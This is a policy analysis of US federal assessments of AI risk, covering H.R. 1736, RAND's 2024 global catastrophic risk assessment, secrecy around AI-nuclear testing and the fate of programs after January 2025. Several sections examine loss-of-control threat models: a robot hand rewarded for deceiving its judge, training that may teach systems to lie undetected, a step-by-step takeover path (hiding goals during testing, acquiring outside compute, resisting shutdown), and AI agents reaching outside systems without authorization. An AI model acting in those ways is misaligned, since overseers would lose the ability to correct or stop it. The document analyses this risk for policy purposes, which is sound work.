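Supporters of H.R. 1736 argue mainly that the government does not know enough about how terrorists use generative AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 1736* calls this growing use a national security threat and says its challenges "are not well understood". Pfluger has said that policies and capabilities "must keep pace with the threats of tomorrow", according to UNB. The bill's focus on real incidents is probably its best feature, because a yearly count of incidents that described what AI contributed to each one would be better evidence than anything DHS published about extremists in 2023 or 2024.

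It would be less informative about weapons. An assessment based on the previous year's incidents could report no AI-assisted biological plots for five years in a row while the models became steadily more helpful to anyone attempting one. DHS would need to add tests of the models, or trials like those researchers have run with beginners, to notice the change. The bill also leaves out hostile governments, ordinary criminals and accidents, so its assessment could not replace the Homeland Threat Assessment.

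The only published objection seems to be about civil liberties. Congress.wiki's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act*, an unsigned summary of the bill, warns that sharing more information among agencies and with fusion centers, where federal and local officials pool intelligence, could lead the government to collect and keep more data about Americans. The concern is reasonable, since studying how people spread extremist messages requires reading many messages. How serious it is depends on the rules DHS would follow, which the summary does not discuss.

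A bigger problem for supporters is that a law may not be enough to get the assessments published. Congress has already ordered the FBI and DHS to produce yearly reports on domestic terrorism. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee found that the Biden administration never released the one due in 2024, and that none had appeared in Trump's second term. Congress has since extended that requirement by five years.

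## Did any assessment consider global catastrophe or loss of control?

Most of the federal assessments considered neither, but Congress had already ordered one that did. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law in December 2022, required DHS and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess dangers that could set back civilization or wipe out humanity. They gave the analysis to a research center that RAND runs for DHS. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) treated AI mainly as something that makes other disasters more likely or more severe. They also considered whether AI could take power away from people altogether, and found "no compelling evidence" that this could happen within 30 years. However, they did not work through the steps by which it might happen, which makes the finding less reassuring.

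Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The 2023 order's definition of a dual-use foundation model mentions this danger, but the order's assessment tasks covered misuse and infrastructure failure instead, and DHS's November 2024 framework left the matter to developers. CISA's category of failures in design comes closest to loss of control, but operators can still switch off a system that fails in this way, as a railway could if it noticed its AI missing cracked rails.

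### What Congress asked for

The U.S. Code defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome "that would result in human extinction". A global catastrophic risk is broader and covers events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

Under these definitions, an AI takeover that left people alive but powerless would be a global catastrophe but not an existential risk. Some philosophers define existential risk more broadly. Nick Bostrom, whose work started much of the academic research on the subject, also includes anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. Willis and colleagues note that one of his examples is a badly programmed superintelligence.

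The statute's examples are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats from "the use and development of emerging technologies". The list doesn't name AI. RAND chose AI to represent emerging technologies and covered synthetic biology under pandemics, which gave it six hazards.

DHS and FEMA had to consult officials from across the government, including the FBI, NASA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The assessment had to cover the next 30 years and include very unlikely scenarios. It also had to include estimates of likelihoods and consequences where these were feasible and credible, and a judgment on whether each risk would probably grow over the next decade.

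The law required the first report to Congress by 23 December 2023 and requires a new one every ten years. RAND announced its published assessment on 31 October 2024, in the newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024). A ten-year cycle is reasonable for supervolcanoes but much too slow for AI. The researchers ran their literature searches in September 2023, when GPT-4 was among the leading models, and the next report isn't due until December 2033.

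### How RAND went about it

The assessment reviews unclassified published work. For each hazard, Willis and colleagues described how it might lead to a catastrophe and considered four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and "reduced human capability". The last includes people's loss of control over their surroundings, so an AI takeover could in principle count as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

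The assessment considered a simpler test from a paper submitted to the United Nations, which defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 million people or does more than $10 trillion in damage. It used this threshold only alongside other measures, because cancer already kills about 10 million people a year and a collapse of government could be catastrophic with far fewer deaths.

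They also decided not to make probabilities the main product, because for new or poorly understood hazards they would have had little confidence in any figure, including one from a formal survey of experts. Instead they used what some researchers call storylines, which trace a chain of events from cause to harm. Storylines let analysts see which links in the chain they understand and where someone could intervene.

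In *Global Existential Risks*, an article carried by the think tank AEI, Pielke (2024) called the RAND report "well done" and focused mostly on its treatment of climate change. He credited the report to DHS, but RAND's researchers say their results do not necessarily reflect the department's views.

### AI as an amplifier

Willis and colleagues argue that AI mostly acts through dangers that people already create, because unlike an asteroid or a nuclear weapon, it has no physical effect of its own. They compare it to "pouring gas on a fire". Someone could use AI to cause a catastrophe, or AI could steer an important system in a way that conflicts with human goals.

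They list five weaknesses that make this possible. AI can give dangerous information to people who mean harm. Developers can give it the wrong goal, it can fail in unfamiliar conditions, attackers can manipulate it, and its errors can be hard to find and fix.

The problem of wrong goals is the most relevant to loss of control. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a robot hand to grab a ball and rewarded it whenever a human observer thought it had succeeded. The system learned to hover the hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grab. Nobody had programmed it to deceive, but it was rewarded for doing so. Training a system to be honest raises the same problem. Developers can penalize only the lies that somebody catches, so the training may make the system better at lying.

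The researchers then describe five ways that AI could contribute to a global catastrophe:

| Catastrophe | Possible contribution of AI | RAND's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | A false warning of an attack, or misplaced confidence that a first strike would succeed | AI misleading a human commander is much likelier than AI launching a weapon |
| Pandemic | Help with designing a dangerous agent | Knowledge isn't enough, since someone still has to make the agent |
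| Environmental damage | Maximizing farm output with no value placed on forests | About as likely as people doing the damage without AI, which "seems high as it is" |
| Breakdown of economic, political and infrastructure systems | Trading errors, manipulation of voters, attacks on AI that runs the power grid | Depends on how fragile and connected the systems already are |
| Human disempowerment | A superintelligent system that takes power and resources from people | No compelling evidence that it could happen within 30 years |

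Their example of economic systems breaking down is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in one day in 2012 because of faulty software. For this kind of disaster to become global, it would have to hit many institutions at once, faster than people could reverse the trades.

The amplifier view has practical advantages. It focuses attention on areas where AI interacts with something dangerous, such as nuclear command systems, and agencies are already responsible for those areas. It also doesn't depend on forecasting superintelligence, since the researchers think existing AI can add "entropy and chaos" to existing problems.

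The amplifier view works badly for loss of control, though. If an AI system takes power for itself, the system is the source of the danger and has no earlier hazard to amplify. The researchers deal with this by listing the disempowerment of human decision-makers among existing risks, which is a stretch. In their final chapter they allow that AI might eventually "pose entirely unique new risks", so they do not hold to the amplifier view throughout.

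### The case against a takeover

Willis and colleagues give a fair account of the worry that developers might build an AI system far more capable than people, or that a system might improve itself to that point. Such a system could have goals that conflict with human interests and might take resources from people to reach them. People might then be unable to understand what it was doing, let alone stop it.

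They reply that the likelihood over a period such as 100 years is unknowable, and that there is no compelling evidence that it could happen in the next 30 years. They add that even if people did lose control of such a system, it is unclear what the system would have to do to cause a catastrophe. They conclude that these scenarios remain "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles".

The 30-year claim has weak support. Its footnote cites two works, one about AI consciousness and one about whether language models gain new abilities suddenly, and neither is enough to establish what AI will be capable of in the 2050s. An AI system doesn't have to be conscious to pursue a goal or resist correction, and abilities that grow gradually can still become very advanced.

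A busy official could also easily misread the sentence to mean that the danger is small. A lack of evidence that AI could take over is not evidence that it couldn't. Elsewhere in the report, the researchers similarly warn that low confidence in an estimate does not mean the event is improbable.

Their third reply is the best one, since many accounts of AI takeover are vague about how a capable AI system would cause a global catastrophe. But the storyline method is meant for this kind of problem. The researchers could have broken the scenario into steps and asked what evidence there was for each. An AI system would have to acquire a goal that its developers did not intend, hide that goal during testing, get access to outside computers, gather money or influence, and resist attempts to shut it down.

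The chapter itself contains some evidence for the early steps toward loss of control. It describes a robot hand that fooled its judge and early research suggesting that training might hide a fault instead of removing it. It also compares AI that could copy itself and avoid detection to computer worms, which can replicate faster than people delete them. The evidence for the early steps has grown since, most obviously in 2026, when AI agents reached outside systems without authorization. The last steps, in which a system becomes powerful enough to overcome governments, are still speculative. Congress would have learned more from an account of which steps had evidence and which were speculative than from a general statement that evidence was lacking.

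Another study from the same RAND center also expected limited progress. According to NISO's summary of that study, *Artificial Intelligence and Critical Infrastructure (Rand Analysis)* (2024), AI would "very likely" still be narrow after ten years. Willis and colleagues describe narrow AI as systems whose outputs relate to a single cognitive domain, such as classifying images. Yet they also describe large language models as general in purpose and able to perform many tasks that nobody explicitly trained them to do. Such models don't fit well in the narrow category, but they don't match people at everything either, so we can infer little about how dangerous AI could become from a forecast that it will stay narrow.

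RAND has since paid the subject more attention. The web page for its Center on AI, Security, and Technology lists a 15 September 2026 paper on US strategy for superintelligence, with the comment that "a growing number of experts" believe superintelligence is possible. The paper doesn't contradict the 2024 assessment, which did not call superintelligence impossible, but it treats superintelligence as a matter of national strategy and not only of philosophy.

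Some also argue that the government should spend little time on such scenarios. Willis and colleagues quote Joy Buolamwini, an AI researcher, who argues that systems already causing harm are more dangerous than hypothetical ones because they are real, and that the hypothetical ones draw away money and lawmakers' attention. This is a serious objection to a large program against AI takeover, but a much weaker one to assessing the danger, which costs little by comparison and which Congress had asked for even where the likelihood was very low. On the other side, the researchers mention the hundreds of experts and public figures who declared in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

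### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

Willis and colleagues give no estimate of their own. They call the risk "deeply uncertain", a technical term for cases where analysts do not know or cannot agree on how the main forces interact, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. Part of the uncertainty comes from the amplifier view, since without a credible probability of nuclear war, nobody can calculate how much AI adds to it.

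They do report what other researchers found by asking experts:

| Survey | People asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | 352 | 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI is "extremely bad", such as human extinction |
| AI researchers, 2019 (slightly different question) | 296 | 2% |
| AI researchers, 2022 | 559 | 5% |
| Forecasting study, including 32 people with AI expertise | 80 | 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 |

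The forecasting study is the most relevant because 2050 falls within the 30 years that the Act covers. The 5% risk it estimates would be far higher than the risk from some of the other hazards. The researchers report that an asteroid large enough to devastate the planet strikes about once every 10 million years, or roughly a 3-in-a-million chance over 30 years.

The asteroid estimate deserves much more trust than the AI estimate because it is based on evidence from craters and telescopes. The AI estimate is opinion, and many of the 80 people who gave it had backgrounds in studying existential risk, a field that probably attracts people who were already worried. Even so, the researchers don't reconcile the surveys with their own conclusion. If they thought the experts were wrong about the period to 2050, they should have explained why. Otherwise, they should have given a 1-in-20 chance more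 than a few paragraphs.

The assessment is also inconsistent about whether the risk is growing. A table in the AI chapter states that the risks "will continue to grow" over the next decade, and another in the final chapter marks the risk as increasing. Both tables are more definite than the text beside the second one, which says the uncertainties are too large to determine the change with any confidence.

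### The comparison with pandemics

Willis and colleagues could be much more specific about pandemics because pandemics have a long history. They cite estimates that the annual chance of an influenza pandemic that kills nearly 6 million people or more is 1%, and that the annual chance of one as deadly as the 1918 pandemic, relative to population, is less than 0.02%. If those odds held for 30 years, the chance of at least one pandemic would be about 26% for the first kind and under 0.6% for the second.

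These figures are rough but useful. A government can decide how much vaccine capacity a 26% chance justifies and revise the estimate after each outbreak, which it can't do if the risk is only described as "deeply uncertain".

Historical death rates are also a limited guide to future ones. As an exercise, the researchers take the death rate from the first years of the plague of Justinian, which killed 20% to 25% of people in the affected areas, and apply it to a world of 10 billion people in 2050. The result is 2 billion to 2.5 billion deaths. They warn against taking this figure literally because medicine and public health have improved so much since the sixth century.

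The most useful comparison for AI is with engineered pandemics, which have little evidence behind them either:

| | AI | Natural pandemics | Engineered pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Little data and little rigorous modeling | Strong evidence that they will become more common | Little evidence |
| Likelihood | Expert surveys only | Yearly odds for influenza | No figure |
| Explanation of how it would happen | General weaknesses and broad pathways | Spread from animals, helped by travel and the loss of habitats | Five steps from obtaining a pathogen to releasing it |
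| Response and recovery | "Not applicable" | Faster medical countermeasures, better public communication, disaster recovery | The same |

The researchers analyzed engineered pandemics despite the lack of data. They explained that an attacker would have to complete all five steps, considered which steps had become easier, and compared three technical approaches by difficulty. They concluded that many more people now had the knowledge and tools, and that intent was perhaps the most important remaining limit. The analysis did not produce a probability, but it shows where a government could intervene. They could have analyzed loss of control in the same way.

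### Recommendations without a recovery plan

For AI, Willis and colleagues recommend building safe systems and deploying them safely, including human oversight of decisions in dangerous fields, monitoring after release, and being able to change a system or return to an earlier version. They also list a pause in AI development until safety measures catch up. They saw the 2023 order as a step toward several of these goals, but President Trump revoked it less than three months after RAND announced the report.

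Some of this advice would fail in the worst case. Rolling back a system helps when a software update goes wrong, but operators who have lost control of the system can no longer roll it back. The researchers had themselves warned that an AI system that behaves adversarially might be hard to shut down. They also noted that companies that profit from a system do not always bear the consequences of its mistakes, which is a reason not to leave the safeguards entirely to developers.

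The researchers give response and recovery measures for five of the six hazards but not for AI, arguing that an AI catastrophe could happen in too many undefined ways. This is hard to reconcile with their view of AI as an amplifier. If AI mostly makes pandemics, wars and blackouts worse, then vaccines, food stockpiles and backup power would also help people recover from an AI-assisted disaster. The final chapter similarly recommends measures that work against several hazards at once.

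The gap matters because Congress wanted a plan as well as an assessment. *Senate Report 117-254*, on an earlier version of the bill, describes a strategy to provide for people's basic needs after a catastrophe, coordinate with states, companies and charities, and arrange relief supplies with allied countries. The strategy would also have encouraged people to prepare so that they relied less on the government. The final law kept the main idea. Willis and colleagues explain that it requires DHS and FEMA to add a strategy for protecting civilians to the government's emergency plans, lead a national exercise to test it, and update the strategy with the lessons learned.

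RAND supplied only the assessment. In 2024, its researchers described their work as the foundation for meeting the Act's other requirements, which implies that the strategy and the exercise were still to come.

They advised the government to write plans for hazards with adequate evidence, such as small asteroids. For AI, they recommended more research, along with scenarios and exercises that test how a strategy would hold up in many possible futures. This is sensible as long as the research doesn't become a reason to put off planning. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argues in *Converging Risks* that AI is changing so quickly that waiting for definitive evidence may be risky. FEMA could start planning without settling the argument about superintelligence. For example, it could hold an exercise about a long blackout in which grid operators can neither trust their AI systems nor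 shut them down, and see which of its existing plans still work.

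## What was kept from the public?

DHS never published the 17 sector assessments, and the government has not released the findings of its nuclear tests of AI models. CWMD finished its report on weapons on time in April 2024, and DHS published it that June. There is no public evidence that the report had a classified annex. The case for secrecy is strong for nuclear weapons design, but much weaker for the sector assessments, which mostly covered ordinary uses of AI.

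### Three kinds of secrecy

Officials classify information when they judge that its release could damage national security. An executive order sets the rules and the three levels of classification: confidential, secret and top secret. A person needs a security clearance and a work-related reason to read a classified document.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 also restricts information about how to design and make nuclear weapons and produce the material for them. This "restricted data" is secret from the moment it exists, without an official having to classify it. The government has traditionally applied the rule even to information that people work out on their own. A company that tests whether its AI model can design a nuclear weapon might therefore hold restricted data if the model succeeds.

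The third kind of secrecy covers unclassified information that agencies consider sensitive. DHS long marked such documents "For Official Use Only", a label that still appeared on the leaked draft of its 2026 threat assessment. Since 2010 the government has been replacing this and similar labels with a single category, Controlled Unclassified Information. Agencies may use it only where a law, regulation or government-wide policy calls for protecting the information. Readers don't need a security clearance, but they do need a lawful government purpose.

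Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for a document, but properly classified information and restricted data are exempt from release. "For Official Use Only" is not an exemption, so an agency that wants to withhold a document with that marking must find an exemption that applies, such as the one for companies' confidential business information. It must then release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

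A document can also stay unpublished simply because nobody has decided to release it. The table shows what is known about each assessment.

| Assessment | Public | Withheld | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWMD's report on AI and CBRN threats | The 24-page report and an earlier fact sheet | Nothing on record | Whether CWMD also wrote a classified analysis |
| Energy Department's report on AI and nuclear threats | That the department was working on it in 2024 | The report, which is classified | Whether the department finished it, and what it concluded |
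| 17 sector assessments | CISA's combined findings, GAO's grades, and a summary of the energy assessment | The assessments themselves | Which sector received which grade |
| Treasury's report on AI and cybersecurity in finance | The report | Nothing on record | Which company made which statement |
| National Academies' biosecurity study | The study | Nothing on record | Whether classified evidence would have changed its findings |
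| Homeland Threat Assessments | Editions up to October 2024 | The draft for 2026, apart from what leaked | What the draft says about AI |
| RAND's global catastrophic risk assessment | The report | Nothing on record | Whether DHS shares its conclusions |
| Energy Department's nuclear tests of Claude models | That they took place, and on which models | The findings | How much help the models could give |

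### How the weapons report came out

On 29 April 2024, DHS (2024) announced that it was "unveiling new resources", including CWMD's report. The press release had a link "to read the DHS report", but it led only to a fact sheet. The wording caused some confusion. Nextgov wrote that DHS had released the report, while MeriTalk more accurately described the release as "select portions" of it.

Some weeks later, Callahan told FedScoop that the president's advisers had recommended making the report public. DHS does not seem to have explained why publication took two months. The order asked for a report to the President, so the White House probably decided whether to publish it, and the wait is not good evidence that the contents were sensitive.

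Accounts also differ on the date of publication. MeriTalk gives Friday, 21 June, and Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) is consistent with that, placing the release in the week before its own article. Bloomberg Government, which says it was the first to see the report, wrote that DHS made it public on Monday, 24 June. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats* also cites a DHS statement from that Monday. DHS probably put the report online on Friday and announced it on Monday.

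Neither these accounts nor the DHS press release mentions a classified annex. Defense One calls the June document "the full report". Callahan mentioned a classified document in her interviews with FedScoop, Nover and the Washington AI Network (2024), but each time she meant the Energy Department's separate report on nuclear threats. Readers could easily mistake that report for an annex to hers.

Callahan's remark to Nover about not giving away "too many secrets" also doesn't show whether her report had an annex. CWMD routinely handles classified intelligence, so she would have had to be careful either way.

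### Grades without names

GAO did not link its findings to agencies or sectors, citing "potential sensitivity", but it did not say the assessments were classified. It sent a draft of its audit to all nine sector agencies, so they could comment on the findings before publication.

The companies in each sector had no such chance. For example, one assessment identified no ways to reduce risk, but GAO did not say which. If it was the water assessment, a water utility would have had good reason to look for advice elsewhere. The public also can't tell which agency estimated a likelihood, so critics of the other agencies can't point to its work as an example.

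Sensitivity is a better reason to withhold an assessment's contents than to withhold its grade. An attacker would learn little from hearing that a particular agency had not documented its sources. Hearing that an agency had listed no protective measures might be more useful, but even then the attacker would learn more about a document written in 90 days than about any particular site's defenses.

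There appears to be no published Freedom of Information Act request for the assessments, and no release of them. A request might produce some material, although the agencies would probably withhold details that companies had given them in confidence, and a separate law protects some of the infrastructure information that companies voluntarily share with DHS. But each assessment also had a section on method and a list of AI uses, and the agencies would struggle to justify withholding much of that, since DHS has already published the categories of use.

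### Testing a model on secrets

Testing whether an AI model could help someone build a nuclear weapon requires knowing which answers are right. Some of those answers are restricted data, which most AI companies cannot access.

OpenAI acknowledged this problem in its system card for o1, a model from 2024. The company had used no classified information or restricted data, so it could not properly assess certain steps in developing a weapon. It believed that o1, with its safeguards, could not give meaningful help, but stressed that this conclusion was "limited by what we can test". A comprehensive evaluation would need the Energy Department's involvement. OpenAI could test o1's knowledge of the open literature, but could not tell if the model had correctly filled in what that literature leaves out.

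The government's solution was to test the model in a top secret environment. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and it later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot program was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The company did not disclose the findings, but it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations so that they could run their own tests.

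In October 2024, President Biden extended this approach in a National Security Memorandum on AI. The White House gave the AI Safety Institute the lead on voluntary, unclassified tests of new models, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems that act on their own. It assigned nuclear risk to the Energy Department instead.

The department had 120 days to seek the ability to test models quickly for nuclear and radiological dangers, using restricted data and classified threat information where necessary. It was to complete its first evaluations within 180 days, each no more than 30 days after NNSA received the model. Testers were to evaluate models as received and, where appropriate, after further training or other changes that might make them more capable. Testing modified models is important because someone who steals or downloads a model can modify it too.

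The provisions on nuclear testing do not require even a short public version of the results. Agencies had to share their test results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, as far as the rules on classified information allowed. The Energy Department also had to send the President a yearly summary, with a recommendation on whether any model needed correcting. All the deadlines for these tests fell after Biden left office.

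The memorandum also extended classified testing beyond nuclear weapons. The National Security Agency was to build classified tests for cyberattacks, an area in which the government adopted a classified benchmark in 2026. The Energy Department, DHS and the AI Safety Institute were to plan classified evaluations of chemical and biological dangers. Their plan had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for offensive weapons work. Secrecy makes that mistake more likely, because a foreign government that cannot see the tests may assume they are for developing weapons.

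Part of the memorandum was secret, so the public text is an incomplete account of what agencies had to do. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* quotes Maher Bitar, a White House national security official, who said in June 2024 that a portion would remain classified.

### A way around the problem

A developer cannot easily fix its model if it is not allowed to know what the model got right. In 2025 NNSA and Anthropic found a partial solution. NNSA drew up a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a nuclear weapon, in a form it could legally share with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones.

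Because Anthropic could not show NNSA its users' conversations and NNSA could not share its secrets, they tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts. NNSA checked whether the results matched the correct labels. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

By these figures, nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were about weapons. In real use almost none are, so false alarms matter far more than they did in the test. The test's result of zero false alarms also came from a fairly small set of harmless prompts. In real conversations, the classifier flagged some harmless ones about news from the Middle East. Anthropic says that a second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly cleared them. It also says that the classifier caught its own staff when they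 tried worrying prompts without knowing it was switched on.

Outsiders cannot tell whether NNSA's list covers the most dangerous topics, or how much the agency had to leave out to make it shareable. But the arrangement gave Anthropic usable information without releasing the underlying secrets, and the company offered to share its approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

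### Would openness do more harm than good?

A published list of weaknesses can help attackers choose targets. Suppose a sector assessment reported that 60 water utilities used the same AI product to set chlorine doses, and that the product accepted sensor readings without checking them. An attacker would learn which product to look for and how to exploit it, while the utilities might need a year to replace it.

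Removing the names may protect less than it used to. The October 2024 memorandum warned that AI systems had already extracted "previously inaccessible insight" from redacted and anonymized data, and told defense, energy and intelligence officials to consider this when deciding what to declassify. Someone could give an AI system all 17 redacted assessments, plus companies' press releases and job advertisements, and ask it to work out who uses what.

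Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* gives two reasons for caution about publishing work on AI and nuclear threats. The work may contain information that helps an attacker, or draw attention to a danger that an attacker would otherwise have overlooked. The second reason could justify withholding almost anything if taken too far, and it is hard to weigh because nobody can know how many attackers would have overlooked the danger.

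However, secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch. Almost eight months after DHS published CISA's findings, the public learned from GAO that only one assessment had estimated any likelihoods. GAO found this because its auditors had access to the unpublished documents, so outside checking doesn't always require publication. But GAO checked only whether the assessments were complete. Engineers and researchers who know a sector well might have noticed if an agency had misjudged a threat, but most of them never saw the documents.

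Classifying test questions and answers protects more in nuclear weapons than in biology. The hardest parts of nuclear weapons design are still largely secret, so an attacker would have trouble finding the same information elsewhere. In biology, as Callahan emphasized, much of the relevant information is already on the public internet, though publishing a test that shows which facts matter most, and how to combine them, could still be dangerous.

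For infrastructure, DHS could follow the practice of software security researchers, who report a flaw privately, give the supplier time to repair it, and then publish. The first sector assessments date from January 2024, so many of the AI products they describe have probably changed. DHS could release these assessments without product names, site names, or unrepaired weaknesses. It would first need to check with operators whether each weakness had been repaired, because industrial equipment can stay in service for decades.

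The Energy Department could also publish a little more about its tests of AI models for nuclear risks, such as how many models it has evaluated and whether any needed correcting. Even this would require some care, because naming a model that needed correcting would show people who had already downloaded the uncorrected version which copy to keep.

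## What ended and what continued after January 2025?

The revocation ended the separate requirement for yearly AI sector assessments about a week before the second round was due. Less than seven weeks later, DHS abolished its AI Safety and Security Board. Work that had another legal basis continued. Congress still requires the sector agencies to assess risks in their sectors, and DHS still plans to give them better guidance on AI, though it has postponed this from March 2025 to March 2027.

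### Two orders, three days apart

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the 2023 AI order along with 77 other Biden-era orders and memorandums. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists the AI order 59th. Its introduction criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate policy, but gives no reason for revoking the AI order.

The revocation cancelled Biden's instructions to agencies but did not undo work they had already completed, such as published reports. Voluntary guidelines also remain available until the department withdraws them. The law firm Wiley, in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), considered the fate of many of the agencies' projects uncertain.

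On 23 January, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) directed Trump's science adviser, AI and cryptocurrency adviser, and national security adviser to review every policy, rule and other action that agencies had already taken under the 2023 order. They had to identify any that might get in the way of a new policy, "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or withdraw those actions where the law allowed, or propose doing so.

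The review had no deadline, and the order did not require the three advisers to publish their conclusions. An agency could therefore keep a document, change it or drop it without the public learning how the advisers had judged it. The order did give Trump's budget office 60 days to revise two memorandums on the government's use and purchase of AI.

### The reasons, and the objections

Trump justified Executive Order 14179 by saying that certain AI policies acted as "barriers to American AI innovation". He also wanted AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

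The first reason fits some parts of the 2023 order better than others. The reporting rules for developers of the largest models took effort to follow and might have discouraged some projects. But government officials did the assessments in sections 4.3 and 4.4, and any help from companies was voluntary, so a report on AI in dams, for example, seems unlikely to have held back an AI developer.

The administration could argue that the assessments were a first step toward regulation, since Biden had wanted mandatory infrastructure guidelines and DHS advice on regulating AI models. Opponents of such rules had a reason to stop the process early. But Trump could have cancelled the step toward mandatory rules and kept the assessments, and he gave no reason in either of his orders for not doing so.

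His own Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a classified process for judging the cyber capabilities of frontier models, so he did not reject government assessment of AI altogether.

Some of the criticism was about the loss of outside advice. In a 29 January 2025 letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), the writer accepted that every president may choose his own advisers, but called it "brash and shortsighted" to dismiss DHS's advisory committee members without qualified replacements. The writer said this would interrupt national security work and delay legally required activities.

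GAO has not said whether Trump should have revoked the order, but it still maintains that better guidance would help agencies assess AI risks to infrastructure. This is the stronger objection to ending the assessments without replacing them, because the first round showed that agencies knew little about the size of the risks, and stopping after one attempt left them no better informed.

### Duties that did not depend on the 2023 order

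The fiscal 2021 defense authorization act requires sector risk management agencies to identify, assess and prioritize risks in their sectors. A president cannot revoke a statute, and both of Trump's January orders state that they do not affect the authority the law gives agencies.

The 2021 act is much less specific about AI than the 2023 order was. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency is the lead agency for water. If many utilities let AI set their chlorine doses, the agency should consider the danger in its assessment of risks to the sector. But the act does not require it to write a separate AI assessment every year or to follow CISA's AI template. Officials could decide that old pipes and ordinary hackers deserve more attention, and cover AI only briefly. They might be right, but outsiders could not check if the assessment was unpublished.

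Presidential directives fill in much of what the statute leaves open. Federal agencies organize their infrastructure work around these directives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*. The latest was National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), which Biden issued on 30 April 2024. According to CISA's *A Plan to Protect Critical Infrastructure from 21st Century Threats*, the memorandum set up a cycle in which agencies would identify and reduce risks within sectors, across sectors and to the whole nation. The cycle was to end in 2025 with a national plan to replace the one from 2013.

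That cycle could have covered AI risks even without the 2023 order. Trump did not revoke NSM-22 in January 2025, but he told his national security adviser to review every Biden-era national security memorandum and recommend within 45 days which to cancel.

Other work also continued, including the National Academies' biosecurity study and the AI projects at the Treasury and Energy Departments.

The table gives the legal basis and latest known position of the main strands.

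| Strand | Legal basis | Last documented action | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly AI sector assessments | 2023 order; the general duty to assess sector risks comes from the 2021 act | First round in January 2024, revised template in August 2024 | Separate AI requirement ended; GAO's follow-up does not record a second round |
| Better guidance on likelihood and level of risk | GAO recommendation, which DHS accepted | DHS gave a new completion date, reported by GAO as of February 2026 | Still open in July 2026; due by 31 March 2027 |
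| DHS guidelines and framework for AI in infrastructure | 2023 order for the guidelines; DHS wrote the framework with its AI board | CISA still listed the framework in October 2025 | Voluntary, and still available at that date |
| Steps to make the guidelines mandatory | 2023 order | The deadline passed in December 2024 with no known rule | Requirement ended with the revocation |
| AI Safety and Security Board | 2023 order and the DHS secretary's power over advisory committees | Termination notice in March 2025 | Abolished from 7 March 2025 |
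| CWMD | Statute and yearly funding | DHS reported on the office's work in 2025 | Active in 2025, with no AI work in that report |
| CISA staffing | Statute and yearly funding | Hiring plans in November 2026 | Nearly 1,000 employees below January 2025, but recruiting |
| Framework for screening synthetic DNA orders | 2023 order | Trump ordered a revision or replacement in May 2025 | Subject to that order |

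### The second round and GAO's recommendation

The agencies were due to submit their second assessments by the end of January 2025. CISA's improved template had been available to them since August, so some agencies may have nearly finished when the requirement ended. GAO does not say in its follow-up whether any agency submitted one.

The second round would have been useful even with the remaining gaps in the template, because it would have been the first chance to see how quickly AI use had changed in each sector, including whether generative AI had become more common, as CISA expected.

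DHS also missed its 31 March 2025 deadline for the further guidance GAO had recommended. As of February 2026, the recommendation was still open, with a new completion date of 31 March 2027.

DHS told GAO that it had paused NSM-22 under Executive Order 14239 of March 2025, while the government reviewed its policies on preparedness and infrastructure. DHS did not expect final guidance for the agencies until June 2026. That guidance would end the review, but agencies would need more time to plan and carry out the changes.

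DHS described the work as delayed, and the follow-up does not record it telling GAO that the revocation had made the recommendation pointless. This suggests that the department still expected agencies to assess AI risks in some form, perhaps as part of their general sector assessments.

The pause reasonably excuses part of the delay, because detailed instructions might soon have been useless if the White House was about to change what agencies had to assess. But Trump signed Executive Order 14239 only 13 days before DHS's original deadline, by which time the department should have written most of the guidance. Guidance on estimating likelihood would also have been useful under almost any new policy, because the agencies' statutory duty to prioritize risks had not changed.

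If DHS meets its new deadline, the guidance will arrive more than three years after the first assessments, and possibly before anyone has decided whether agencies must again write separate AI assessments.

### What the pause is for

The White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) required the national security adviser to review NSM-22 and other infrastructure policies within 180 days and recommend which to revise, cancel or replace. The order does not itself pause NSM-22, but DHS says the government paused it to carry out that instruction.

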